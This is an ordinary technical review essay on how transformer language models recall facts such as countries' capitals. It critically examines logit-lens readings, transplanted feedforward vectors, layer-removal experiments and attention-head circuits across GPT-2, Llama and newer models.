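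A model can also become confident in a wrong answer in its late layers. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers that models gave with at least 95% probability. Through the first 85% of the layers, the top token led the runner-up by at most 0.3 logits. The lead then grew past 4 logits within three layers, which makes the top token more than 50 times as probable as the runner-up. Base models rarely showed this surge. But after post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, the surge accompanied 1,366 confident errors in Mistral-7B and 2,061 in Qwen3-14B.

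The paper selected answers by their final confidence, which partly accounts for the late rise. The rise is still evidence against universal suppression, especially in assistants. Lv and colleagues saw a similar contrast between Llama-2-7B, which gave the capital an average probability of 29.11%, and its chat version, which gave it 76.60%.

### The signature in newer models

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) is the closest recent counterpart to the original experiment, but its tasks have two steps instead of one. One task is to find a word's antonym and translate it into Spanish. For "bogus", the intermediate result is "authentic" and the answer is "auténtico". Khandelwal and Pavlick gave Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models prompts with ten solved examples and no instructions, and analysed cases in which the model could do each step separately.

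Averaged across all the tasks that Llama 3 3B answered correctly, the lens showed the original word first, then the intermediate step, then the answer. This extends the crossing pattern to newer models, but the intermediate step doesn't appear in every task. It is clearly visible in the antonym task, but when the model correctly gives the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never appears.

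In most examples, the intermediate step either ranks near the top at some layer or stays low at every layer. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured its highest reciprocal rank across layers and found that it was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 in 82% of examples. In the four other models they tested, the share ranged from 77% to 85%. Similar tasks can also leave different traces, as adding 10 and doubling the result does compared with adding 100 and doubling. Whether a task shows an intermediate step is related to the geometry of its word embeddings.

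Across tasks, the visibility of the intermediate step was only weakly related to the model's accuracy (r² = 0.22, or about a fifth of the variation). In several tasks, the step was also visible when the model answered incorrectly.

These results are not a strict replication of the work on GPT-2, because Merullo and colleagues read only the final position, while Khandelwal and Pavlick took the strongest signal at any position from the query onward. The second method would have counted a director's name that appeared at the film title's position, which makes the name's absence more striking.

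The absence could still be a failure of the lens. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained a lens for every layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They tracked which directions of the residual stream each lens relied on most. These directions shift during roughly the first 20% of the layers, stay stable for the next 59%, and turn toward the unembedding in the last 21%.

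In the middle phase, the trained lens came to rank the model's final token first at about 56% of positions, while the plain logit lens did so at only 3% to 10%. The plain lens became useful only in the last phase, where it reached 30% to 50%.

These phases describe something different from argument formation, function application and saturation. Lombardo and colleagues used ordinary text, did not track subjects or answers, and made no interventions. Their result is relevant here mainly to timing. In a recent model, the plain lens may show "Warsaw" only when late layers rewrite it in a form the unembedding can decode, well after the model has computed it. The last phase takes up a nearly constant number of layers, so in a deeper model the plain lens would miss a larger share of the computation.

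Khandelwal and Pavlick checked for this kind of failure with a different decoder, the token identity patchscope. It inserts an internal vector into a separate prompt of repeated tokens, so that the model itself outputs the token the vector represents. The results were similar, but this decoder is designed to recover the next token, so it could also miss an intermediate one.

Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens, rather than the plain lens, to time when answers surfaced for facts that the models recalled correctly. Single-token answers first surfaced around layer 15 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B and around layer 20 of 32 in Llama 3 8B. The first token of a longer answer did not surface until about layer 25 in both. "Two thirds of the way through" is therefore still roughly right, but the depth varies with the model and the length of the answer. The researchers did not track the subject, so they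 could not tell whether it surfaced before the answer.

### Whether the model uses what the lens shows

The model may not use every token that is visible at an intermediate layer. In the zero-shot Poland prompt, "Poland" ranks first for five layers and then disappears from the prediction. *PatchLens* notes that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token.

It is also unclear from a crossing alone what the feedforward layer is doing. Lv and colleagues describe a case in OPT-1.3B, a 24-layer model from Meta, with a prompt about the capital of England. The constant part of one feedforward output had a cosine similarity of 0.778 with the direction from "England" to "not", but only 0.1 with the direction from "England" to "London". They conclude that "London" gained there only because "England" declined. If that happened often enough, the averaged curves could form an X without any layer computing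 a capital.

The lens can also miss a layer's effect. When Lv and colleagues applied it to the output of the feedforward layer that switches GPT-2 Small's prediction from the country to the capital, it gave both words a probability of about zero. Yet adding that output to the stream put the capital ahead, because which word ranks higher depends only on the difference between their scores.

Gupta and colleagues checked lens readings against an intervention, activation patching, in Pythia-6.9B. The tuned lens readings suggested that, on multiple-choice questions, the model first gathers the valid options and then chooses between them. The researchers took the final position's vector from a question about sentiment and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed an exam question with options A to D. When they inserted it in early layers, the model still answered with a letter, but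 when they inserted it in later layers, it answered "positive" or "negative". This change occurred close to the layer where the readings had placed the shift from gathering to choosing, so for this task the lens tracked a real change in what the model could still do.

Khandelwal and Pavlick ran a test closer to argument formation. They had Llama 3 3B translate antonyms into German and took the vector in which the antonym was most visible. They then inserted that vector while the model was translating the antonym of a different word into Spanish. The original Spanish answer became much less likely, and the Spanish translation of the inserted antonym became more likely. Later layers must have used the antonym, because the German prompt never asked for its Spanish translation. However, the likelihood of the inserted antonym's German translation rose about as much, so the vector also carried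 the German answer or the instruction to produce it. The effects were smaller when the intermediate step was the company that makes a product and the answer was the company's headquarters or chief executive, but they were larger where the company had been visible than where it had not.

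## Moving the vector to new prompts and removing the layers that write it

If layer 19 of GPT-2 Medium adds nearly the same vector for every country, the vector it adds for Poland should also turn "China" into "Beijing". Merullo and colleagues tested this by saving a feedforward output from one prompt and inserting it while the model processed another. In a separate experiment, they removed feedforward layers to see which questions the model could still answer.

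### The transplant

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the one-shot question about Poland and save the feedforward output of layer 19.
2. Build a context that gives no hint about capitals. It repeats three random words and a country, and stops where the country is due again, as in "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free".
3. Run the model on this context, but replace the feedforward outputs of layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector.
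4. Apply the logit lens after each layer to find the rank of "Beijing", and compare it with the rank in an unmodified run.

Without the change in step 3, the model continues the pattern with "China". The country is therefore already prominent at the final position, and any rise of "Beijing" must come from that change.

Merullo and colleagues repeated this with vectors from an uppercasing prompt and a past-tense prompt. They also tested each vector on words unlike those in its original task: US states, words that are not colours, and irregular verbs. A dash in the table means they do not report that figure.

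| Inserted vector and test words | Answer's average rank before | Average rank after | Answer becomes top token | No real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, countries | 10 | 3 | 21.3% | 37% |
| Capital, US states | 17 | 4 | – | 20% |
| Uppercase, colours | 5 | – | 53.5% | 4% |
| Uppercase, other words | – | – | – | 5% |
| Past tense, regular verbs | 7 | 3 | 7.8% | 19% |
| Past tense, irregular verbs | 6 | 3 | – | 22% |

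The ranks come from average reciprocal ranks, so "third" for capitals means an average of about 0.33. The 21.3% of cases in which the capital came first contribute 0.21 of that. The remaining cases average about 0.15, which corresponds to sixth or seventh place. For past tense, the same calculation puts the answer in about third or fourth place when it is not first.

The vector clearly helps, but it falls well short of a working get_capital function: in the random-word contexts, it produced the correct capital for about one country in five. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, a theoretical paper from 2025 that builds on the experiment, presents the result more strongly, describing the vector as producing the correct capital for words such as "Poland" and "China".

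The vector failed more often on countries than on US states, which is odd because it came from a prompt about a country. Merullo and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 Medium never learned a strong link between some rarely mentioned countries and their capitals. This is plausible, since a constant vector cannot supply a missing link. Repeating the test with only the countries whose capitals the model can name would help check this explanation.

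The saved vector also contains anything specific to the Polish prompt. If that part were large, the transplant would often produce "Warsaw" for other countries. Merullo and colleagues do not mention this error among the common ones, which suggests that the Polish part is small.

### Inserting the vector into real questions

Without a solved example, GPT-2 Medium usually started a full sentence with "The", so its accuracy was 5.6%. When Merullo and colleagues replaced the feedforward outputs of layers 19 to 23 with the capital vector, accuracy rose to 33.0%.

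This is a large gain, but on an easier test. The question already mentions the capital of Poland, so the vector does not have to supply the relation and may only have to make a city name more likely than "The". The gain was only about 4% on past tense, where the prompt makes the expected form of the answer clearer.

The uppercasing vector also works in reverse. Merullo and colleagues report that subtracting it in the middle layers turns an initial capital into a lowercase letter, though they describe this only qualitatively. Their numbers come from coloured-object prompts that call for a capitalised answer:

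| Top third of feedforward layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Left intact | 41% |
| Removed | 4.5% |
| Replaced with the uppercasing vector | 29.5% |
| Replaced with the vector's negative | 0% |

One fixed vector recovered 25 of the 36.5 points lost when the layers were removed. This is the paper's best evidence that a constant can replace most of what a layer contributes, because it compares the vector with an empty replacement as well as with the intact model. But the task was capitalising a word, which is a matter of spelling, so the result may not carry over to facts.

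### Which layers, words and models it works for

Replacing the output of a single layer raises the answer's rank, but not to first place. The gain is about the same for any one layer from 18 onward. This fits Merullo and colleagues' view that several consecutive layers make similar updates.

However, replacing six layers also inserts six copies of the vector. Suppose "China" leads "Beijing" by 4 logits and each copy reduces the lead by 1. One copy would leave "China" ahead, but six would put "Beijing" ahead by 2, whatever those layers normally do. The six-layer version's success is therefore weak evidence that all six layers usually write this vector.

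The last feedforward layer probably does not recall facts by adding a relation vector. *Darkness Visible* (2026) found that in a 12-layer model, this layer mostly amplifies tokens that are already strong candidates. The layer's own contribution put the correct answer in the top ten for only 18 of 160 factual prompts.

Deleting the original outputs may also help by itself. Lv and colleagues found that the last layer suppresses the correct answer, so overwriting its feedforward output could raise "Beijing" even if the new vector contributed nothing. Ruling this out would require deleting the six outputs without adding anything. Merullo and colleagues did this for uppercasing on the coloured-object prompts, but in the random-word contexts they compared the transplant only with the unmodified model.

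The vector also works less well when the tokenizer splits the answer. "Purple" is two tokens, "Pur" and "ple", so the uppercasing vector has to turn "purple" into "Pur", which begins many unrelated words. Merullo and colleagues compared 100 words that are a single token when capitalised with 100 that split, and the correct first token was much less probable for the words that split. Some of the failures on capital cities may have the same cause.

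In GPT-J, vectors recorded from the same prompts had a strong effect on uppercasing but a weak one on capitals and past tense. GPT-J may recall capitals in a less general way, or the researchers may have inserted the vectors at the wrong layers, since the best layers differ between models. They chose layers 18 to 23 because these gave good results in GPT-2 Medium, so the success rates for that model are probably somewhat inflated.

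### Applying a rule or promoting capitals

When the transplant failed, the top token was usually still the country, but sometimes it was an unrelated city, such as Vienna for Armenia. This second error is expected from a vector that raises the score of every capital. If the residual stream contains little about Yerevan, a better-known capital will score higher.

The vector gave the right capital for 21.3% of countries, which a general push toward capitals cannot explain by itself. If nothing in the model's state linked China to Beijing, the vector would favour the same city every time and be right for about one country in 248, or 0.4%.

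But the vector could just promote capitals in general, while the rest of the network matches each capital to its country. By the selection condition, a preference for Beijing that holds only for China must already be in the residual stream or come from later layers.

Several controls would help to settle what the vector contributes:

- **A word that has no capital.** Put "piano" where the country was. If capitals still fill the top ranks, the vector promotes them regardless of the subject.
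- **The wrong capitals.** Track Paris and Vienna in the context about China. If they rise as much as Beijing does, the vector is not selecting among capitals.
- **Other vectors of equal length.** Insert a random vector, or one from prompts about official languages. This would show how much of the gain comes from disturbing the layers or deleting their outputs.
- **A vector made only from capitals.** Construct a vector that raises the scores of capitals and does nothing else. If it works as well as the recorded one, the recorded vector needs no further content to explain the result.

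Nobody seems to have run these controls on a vector from a feedforward layer. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports something close to the last one in GPT-J, using a vector built from attention heads. The vector's five highest-scoring tokens were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. The original vector gave 83.2% accuracy on capitals, and a substitute that matched only its top 100 tokens gave 58.1%. In four of the five other tasks, the substitute scored below 6%.

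So for capitals in particular, promoting a list of likely answers may account for much of the effect. I would not rely on the exact figures, because the substitute's accuracy had a standard deviation of 18.5 points across runs. Matching the scores of the whole vocabulary gave only 29.0% accuracy, although it should have made a better copy.

### Transplants in newer models

No one appears to have directly repeated the original transplant of a feedforward output in a newer model. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) comes closest, with experiments on Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-2, but it moved the whole residual stream at the final position instead of one layer's output.

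In one test, Agarwal gave the model a question about the capital of France and replaced its final-position vector with one from a question about the language of Japan. The answer "French" would mean that the model had applied the new relation to the original subject, while "Japanese" would mean that the inserted vector already contained the answer to the question it came from.

At the most effective layer in each model, the model applied the new relation to the original subject in 79% to 86% of cases and copied the inserted answer in at most 11%. In a related test that also changed both subject and relation, random vectors produced either kind of answer less than 1% of the time. Vectors from unrelated prompts led the model to apply the new relation to the original subject at most 3% of the time.

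These controls rule out copying and general disturbance as the main explanation, but not a push toward a class of answers. If the inserted vector raised the scores of all languages and later layers then brought in information about France, the result would also be "French". Enough layers remained for this to happen, because the relation began to control the answer 10 to 16 layers before the subject did. Merullo and colleagues, by contrast, inserted their vector only after the country was already at the final position.

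Agarwal also added a constant vector, the average difference between final-position states for two relations with the same subject. Adding it in the middle layers switched the answer to the new relation 62% to 77% of the time, compared with at most 1.5% for random directions. This is good evidence that a nearly fixed vector can specify a relation in newer models, though it doesn't show which component writes the vector.

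*Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure of success, comparing the effect of transplanting a change of subject with the effect of changing the subject in the prompt itself.

Chen and colleagues use two pieces of software, SLIB and JDeveloper, in one example. JDeveloper's developer is Oracle Corporation and its programming language is Java. Replacing "SLIB" with "JDeveloper" in a question changes the model's internal state. They recorded such changes in questions about one of these relations and added them halfway through the network while the model processed a question about the other. They then measured how much "Oracle Corporation" gained relative to "Java" as the model's answer.

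On average, the transplant predicted the true shift with less error than assuming no shift, by 45% in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 49% in Llama-3.2-1B. But most of what it reproduced was common to both questions, such as "Oracle Corporation" gaining on "Java" whichever of the two the question asked for. It did not reliably reproduce the part specific to each relation. In Llama-3.2-1B, its error on that part was 11% larger than the error from assuming no shift.

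In a follow-up with new subjects, larger Qwen and Llama models did better on the relation-specific part. The small models' results are still a reason for caution about the work on GPT-2 Medium, which is even smaller. A transplant can raise the right answer's rank mostly by producing a general shift, and comparing the rank before and after the transplant cannot show whether this happened.

### Removing the feedforward layers

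The transplants test whether a feedforward output is enough to change the answer. Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the model needs these outputs, by removing feedforward layers while leaving attention in place. They started from the top of the network and removed a few more layers each time.

The experiments compared abstractive prompts, where the answer is absent from the prompt, with extractive prompts, where the model can copy it. The two versions of the coloured-objects task differ by one character. If the answer in the solved example is "Silver", the model must turn "brown" into "Brown", but if it is "silver", the model can copy "brown" unchanged. For capitals, the extractive prompt states the answer before asking the question.

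In BLOOM, the largest model tested, removing 24 feedforward layers, which hold about 39 billion parameters, lowered accuracy on the abstractive coloured-object prompts by 73 points, to 1%. Accuracy on the extractive prompts fell by only 17 points. The trend was the same in the other five models and on the task about capitals.

The results suggest that attention can copy a word without much help from the late feedforward layers, while recalling or transforming a word depends on them. However, the comparison with the most closely matched prompts again involves capital letters. The evidence on factual recall comes from the capital cities task, where the extractive prompt is longer and much easier than the one that requires recall.

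Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, found a similar asymmetry by adding steering vectors to three newer models on question-answering benchmarks. They could make a model copy from the prompt by intervening at several places. Getting a model to ignore the prompt and recall an answer was more fragile and depended on intervening at the answer's tokens.

### Does the removal damage something else?

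Removing a third of a model's feedforward layers gives each remaining component input unlike any it received in training, so recall could fail for reasons that have little to do with where the model stores facts.

The extractive prompts weaken this objection somewhat, because the damaged model can still follow the question and produce the right word. But the same damage can affect accuracy differently on the two kinds of prompt. Suppose the removal reduces the correct token's lead by 3 logits on both. If the lead was 6 when the model could copy the token and 2 when it had to recall it, only recall would fail.

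In the Poland example, "Warsaw" became the top token three layers earlier when the prompt stated the answer than when the model had to recall it. Removing layers from the top down therefore reaches the steps that produce a recalled answer before those that produce a copied one. The result provides little evidence about whether copying depends on earlier feedforward layers.

In *More Than Memory*, Yang (2026) had models find an answer planted in a long text, skipped one feedforward layer at a time, and measured the margin between the correct answer and its closest competitor instead of accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, when the question used the same words as the planted sentence, skipping a layer reduced the margin for 22 of the 28 layers. So feedforward layers contribute when the answer is in the prompt, although Yang counted any change above 0.1 logits, and a change that small often doesn't alter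 the answer.

Skipping a layer could also increase the margin, as it did for four layers of Qwen2.5-7B, including the last. Across four models and two kinds of question, the last feedforward layer worked against the correct answer in seven of eight cases. The largest effect was in Qwen3.5-9B, where skipping that layer widened the margin by 3.5 logits. When researchers remove a whole block of layers, helpful and harmful effects may partly cancel, which could be one reason BLOOM's extractive accuracy fell so little.

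A layer's role also depended on the task. When the question paraphrased the planted sentence instead of repeating its words, 60% of the layers changed roles, for example from helping to hindering. This makes it hard to defend a simple division between layers that recall and layers that do not.

Backup routes can also hide the effect of removing a layer. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) looked for minimal sets of layers that had to process the subject before Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B could recall a fact about it. Most facts needed several layers, which were often not adjacent. Most facts also had at least one alternative set, deeper and longer than the one the model normally used.

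### More selective removals

Newer models still depend heavily on feedforward layers for facts, but the contrast with attention layers is less clear than in the BLOOM experiment. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) removed several neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much more this affected factual words than function words such as "the". The difference was 9.9 for feedforward layers, 7.1 for attention layers and 9.8 for both together, so the effects are not additive.

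The model's architecture may also matter. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), blocking early feedforward layers sharply reduced recall in GPT and Llama models. In Qwen and a Qwen-based DeepSeek model, blocking early attention layers also had a large effect. In another of the paper's tests, attention played only a small role in those models, so the contrast depends partly on the method. Both results concern early layers, which Merullo and colleagues reached last because they removed layers from the top down.

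In *MemoryLLM*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) separated memory from attention before training a 1-billion-parameter model, by designing its feedforward layers to receive only the embedding of the current token. Halving the output of these layers reduced accuracy by 39% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that they class as recall. Accuracy fell by only 1% to 4% on three of the four tasks they class as reasoning. This contrast is partly misleading, because on one of those three, Winogrande, the intact model scored 52% on questions with two options. Guessing would score about 50%, so accuracy could hardly fall.

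*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes a transformer with an added lookup memory. With the memory switched off, the model kept 29% to 44% of its performance on factual benchmarks but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. This resembles the contrast between abstractive and extractive prompts. But neither this memory nor the layers in *MemoryLLM* are ordinary feedforward layers, which can use everything attention has gathered from the prompt.

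*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, by Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), best answers the objection about removing whole layers. They kept every layer of OLMo-2 7B and edited the feedforward weights in three of them. They split each weight matrix into components and removed those that mattered least to the model's predictions on average over ordinary text. Components that serve only a few specific inputs would be among those removed. Perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the model remained usable.

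| Task | Accuracy kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The difference between recalling and reading an answer is much smaller here than in BLOOM, but it still appears under a far gentler intervention, so general damage is unlikely to fully explain the original result. The edit was not specific to facts, though, since it harmed arithmetic even more than recall.

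Its effect also varied greatly between relations. Accuracy changed by only a few points for relations that come up often in training text, such as a country's largest city. It fell by 78% for the link between a company and its chief executive, one of the rarest relations in the test.

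## How attention heads deliver the subject and the feedforward layer turns it into the answer

In the random-word contexts, the country was already at the final position when Merullo and colleagues inserted their vector, but in an ordinary question, attention heads have to move it there. Lv and colleagues traced how the heads do this in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, and then analysed the feedforward layers that follow. They used 225 prompts, combining 15 templates with 15 countries. Heads are named by layer and number, counting from zero, so L9H8 is head 8 in layer 9.

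### The heads that carry the country

To find the important heads, Lv and colleagues replaced a head's output at the final position with an average that no longer identified the country, and measured the effect on the prediction. Two heads, L9H8 and L10H0, stood out. Both attend from the final position to the country, and the more strongly they attend to it, the more their output points toward the country's unembedding row. The correlation is 0.77 for L9H8 and 0.90 for L10H0. Lv and colleagues say that such heads pass the argument, while other researchers call them mover heads.

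A head's output is the sum of contributions from every token it attends to, so these correlations do not isolate the country's contribution. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a single token's contribution directly, by multiplying the attention weight on that token by the vector the head produces from it. According to the paper, it is still unclear how relation signals are divided among the tokens of a prompt.

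It is also unclear what determines where the heads attend. Lv and colleagues tried to trace this backwards and found many scattered heads, each with little effect. When the prompt includes a solved example, two more heads become influential. L8H11 moves the country to the final position a layer earlier, and L8H6 attends to the capital in the example, which may signal that the answer should be a city.

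Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, lower the country's score. When Lv and colleagues blocked them, the score fell less in layer 10 but still fell sharply in layer 11. So attention accounts for some of the switch from country to capital.

### Part of the function is already inside the heads

An attention head supplies the answer itself if the matrix it applies to its input turns the vector for "Poland" into something close to "Warsaw". Lv and colleagues found that L9H8 does this for some countries, although the country still ranks above its capital after layer 9.

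Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, looked for such mappings in six models without running any prompts. They combined each head's matrix with the embedding and unembedding matrices, which gives a score for every pair of input and output tokens. A head counted as mapping countries to capitals if the right capital was among the top 10 tokens (25 in Llama models, which have larger vocabularies) for at least 15% of countries. In GPT-2 XL, 60 of the 1,200 heads met this standard, as did 31 heads in Pythia 12B, 26 in Llama-3.1 70B and 5 in Llama-3.1 8B. The best head in Pythia 12B had the right capital among its top 10 tokens for 97% of countries.

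Elhelo and Geva then removed the highest-scoring heads' outputs at the final position. Pythia 12B's accuracy on capitals fell from 97% to 0%, while removing random heads left it at 95%. Accuracy on unrelated control tasks did not fall.

The removed heads are clearly necessary, but they may not do all of the mapping. A head that writes "Warsaw" may also write "Poland", as L9H8 does, so removing it could also keep "Poland" from later feedforward layers that use it as their argument. Geva and colleagues ran a similar test on cases where attention had delivered the correct attribute, and found the mapping in at least one head's weights in 30.2% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. The test is approximate because it uses token embeddings, while real heads read vectors that earlier layers have changed.

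### Splitting the feedforward output into parts

To see what a feedforward layer does with the heads' outputs, Lv and colleagues fitted a linear regression for each layer:

m ≈ w₀a₀ + w₁a₁ + … + w₁₁a₁₁ + wᵣx + b

Here m is the feedforward output at the final position, aₕ is the output of head h in the same layer, and x is the residual stream before that layer's attention. Each w is a single number, and the intercept b is a vector. The regression uses the same w's and b for all 225 prompts, so any difference between countries in its predictions has to come from the head outputs or x.

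The intercept is close to a direct estimate of a relation vector. A least-squares fit with an intercept has errors that average zero, so

b = o − (w₀ā₀ + … + w₁₁ā₁₁ + wᵣx̄)

where o is the layer's mean output and the bars mark averages over prompts. In other words, b is the constant part of the output after subtracting what the layer typically does to its inputs. Unlike the vector that Merullo and colleagues transplanted from a single prompt, b draws on all 15 countries.

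However, every prompt in the regression asks for a capital, so b still includes whatever the layer adds on any topic.

Lv and colleagues checked the fit by comparing the model's predictions with those it makes from the reconstructed outputs. The KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they match, was 0.21. The average logit of the correct answer was almost the same, at 13.08 and 13.15. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. A constant vector alone might also do well on this check, so replacing each output with its mean would be a useful baseline.

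They also report errors of only about 1% to 2% in most layers, but these figures are probably too low. They divide the square root of the mean squared error by the length of the whole output vector. If they average over the vector's 768 coordinates, as is usual, the numerator is the typical error in one coordinate. The length of the full error would then be √768, or about 28, times larger, which is about 27% of the output's length in layer 10 and 43% in layer 9. The regression would still capture most of the output, but the part it misses could contain much of what distinguishes Warsaw from Beijing.

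### Does the next layer amplify the country?

Lv and colleagues claim that the feedforward layer after L9H8 amplifies that head's output, which makes the country stand out. L9H8 has the highest coefficient in layer 9, but only about 0.08. The head has already added its output to the stream once, so the feedforward layer raises its total contribution from 1 to 1.08. The layer boosts the incoming stream nearly as much, with a coefficient of about 0.06.

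The layer reduces most of the other heads' contributions. The coefficient for L9H11 is about −0.64, so only about a third of that head's output remains. If the country stands out more after layer 9, it is mostly because the layer partly erases other outputs, so "amplifies" is misleading.

The coefficients may not be reliable enough for fine comparisons between heads. Lv and colleagues fitted the regression for each layer four times, leaving out a different quarter of the data each time. The four estimates range only from 0.07 to 0.08 for L9H8, but from −0.33 to −1.43 for L10H8. With only 15 countries, several heads may vary together, which makes their effects hard to separate by regression.

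### From country to capital in layer 10

Layer 10's feedforward output makes the capital rank above the country, but decoding that output with the logit lens reveals neither word. Lv and colleagues therefore compared the output's direction with the directions of both words.

The unembedding rows for a country and its capital define a plane. Projecting a vector onto this plane removes the parts that don't affect the two words' scores. Lv and colleagues projected the layer's output and compared it with the direction from the country's row to the capital's row. The cosine similarity was 0.361 for the whole output and 0.946 for the intercept b.

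If the rows for the country and the capital have equal length, a vector that points exactly from the country to the capital raises the capital's score by as much as it lowers the country's. Function application needs this kind of shift. The whole output is less well aligned, probably because it also includes about a tenth of the incoming stream, in which the country may still score higher than the capital.

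Other similarities that Lv and colleagues report are harder to reconcile with this picture:

| Vector in layer 10 | Cosine with country | Cosine with capital |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before the feedforward layer | 0.213 | 0.197 |
| Feedforward output | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Stream after the feedforward layer | 0.160 | 0.155 |

The feedforward output is slightly closer in direction to the country than to the capital, and so is the residual stream after the addition. Lv and colleagues explain that the capital still scores higher because of the vectors' lengths, since a score depends on length as well as direction.

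Row length alone does not seem to explain the result. For the feedforward output to favour the capital, the capital's row would have to be at least 1.41 times as long as the country's (0.048 divided by 0.034). But the country was ahead before the addition, which requires a ratio below 1.08 (0.213 divided by 0.197). Averaging over different countries, or the learned scale in the final normalisation, could explain the mismatch. The change in the two words' logits would measure the effect more directly than any of these angles.

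### How strong the geometric evidence is

The cosine of 0.946 was computed after projection onto a plane, where a value this high is far more likely by chance than in the original 768 dimensions. It corresponds to an angle of 19 degrees, and a random direction in a plane falls within 19 degrees of a given one about one time in ten. Judging from the cosines above, the projection also discards most of the feedforward output, keeping only about 5% of its length.

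The result is much more convincing if the alignment holds for all 15 pairs, because the same intercept b would then point from France to Paris and from Japan to Tokyo. Lv and colleagues report a single figure for the model, 0.946, without the spread across pairs. If this is an average over the 15 pairs, the worst pair must have a cosine of at least 0.19, since none of the other 14 can exceed 1, and b would favour the capital over the country in every case.

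That would be good evidence for a constant vector that separates capitals from countries, but it would not show that b favours the right capital, because a vector that raised all capitals equally would pass the same test.

Changing the templates to "X's capital is" gave an intercept with almost the same cosine, 0.944. This suggests that the vector does not depend on word order, but the new templates use the same countries, so they add little evidence about other countries. Subtracting b from layer 10's output and checking whether the country stays ahead would be a causal test. Lv and colleagues report such a subtraction only for the last layer, where it reduces the suppression of the capital.

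### Other models and another relation

The intercept also points from subject to answer in other models. The last column shows how often a random direction in the plane would align at least as well.

| Model and relation | Layer | Cosine for b | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, capitals | 10 | 0.946 | 11% |
| GPT-2 Medium, capitals | 15 | 0.661 | 27% |
| GPT-2 Large, capitals | 27 | 0.821 | 19% |
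| Llama-2-7B, capitals | 19 | 0.882 | 16% |
| Llama-2-7B, capitals | 22 | 0.772 | 22% |
| Llama-2-7B chat, capitals | 19 | 0.816 | 20% |
| Llama-2-7B chat, capitals | 22 | 0.864 | 17% |
| GPT-2 Small, developers of products | 8 | 0.635 | 28% |

None of these figures is impressive alone, but all are positive. The timing in GPT-2 Medium is better evidence. Of the model's 24 layers, the layer with the best-aligned intercept is also where the capital first overtakes the country. This match is weaker evidence in GPT-2 Large, because Lv and colleagues used the alignment to help decide which layer applies the function.

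Argument formation and function application overlap in both Llama models. Heads such as L19H8 deliver the country in layer 19, and the feedforward output of that layer already pushes toward the capital.

OPT-1.3B also has argument-passing heads, and L19H15 is the most influential on prompts without examples. The feedforward layer that pushed toward "not" instead of "London" for England is in the next layer, layer 20. Lv and colleagues write that "London" rose there as "England" fell, but their table shows "London" falling from 4.17% to 3.21% and "England" rising from 67.40% to 74.40%. Two rows of the table may be swapped. Either way, the constant part of a late feedforward layer does not always apply the function.

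The products task pairs names such as "iPhone" and "Photoshop" with the companies behind them. L10H0 was active again but L9H8 was not, so Lv and colleagues describe L10H0 as a general head and L9H8 as specific to the capitals task. But the developer became visible in layer 8, two layers before L10H0 acts, so either some other head delivered the product earlier or attention delivered the developer directly.

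### A circuit that leaves out the late feedforward layers

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found a different circuit for capitals, again in GPT-2 Medium, in another paper, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023). They used path patching, which replaces a component's output with one from another run but lets the change reach only chosen later components. Their dataset had 200 pairs of prompts about different countries, drawn from 47 countries whose names and capitals are single tokens.

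In this circuit, feedforward layers 0, 1, 6 and 9 to 14 build up the representation at the country's position. Seven attention heads in layers 14 to 21 then attend to the country and promote its capital directly. The summary of the circuit includes no late feedforward layer at the final position, although feedforward layer 19 made the switch from the country to its capital in the Poland example.

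The two accounts conflict if the late feedforward layer has to look up each capital, but not if it adds the same vector for every country. Path patching between countries cannot detect such a vector, because replacing the layer's output for one country with its output for another would change nothing. Any score that compares "Warsaw" with "Beijing" would also be unaffected by a vector that raises both equally.

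The circuits can therefore be combined. The heads bring in information that favours Warsaw over Beijing, much of it prepared at the country's position, and the late feedforward layer raises capitals above countries. This meets the selection condition and gives the feedforward layer a much smaller role than the name get_capital suggests. Path patching with a different relation, such as "The language of Poland is", instead of a different country would test this directly.

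In theory, a transformer's components can divide the work in other ways. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, prove that a one-layer transformer can store all of a subject's attributes in its embedding and use a small feedforward network to select the requested one. For "capital of Poland", the network passes on the part of Poland's vector that encodes Warsaw and blocks the part that encodes Polish. They also prove that one attention head per relation can do the same job without a feedforward layer.

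Ravfogel and colleagues froze the feedforward network in trained toy models and gave the subjects suitable new embeddings. The network then answered correctly for a new set of facts, so it had learned a general way of selecting attributes. The output of this selection mechanism depends on the subject, unlike a constant vector. A regression like the one by Lv and colleagues could help tell the two mechanisms apart in a real model, because selection would leave more of the useful output outside b.

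### Later evidence on the heads

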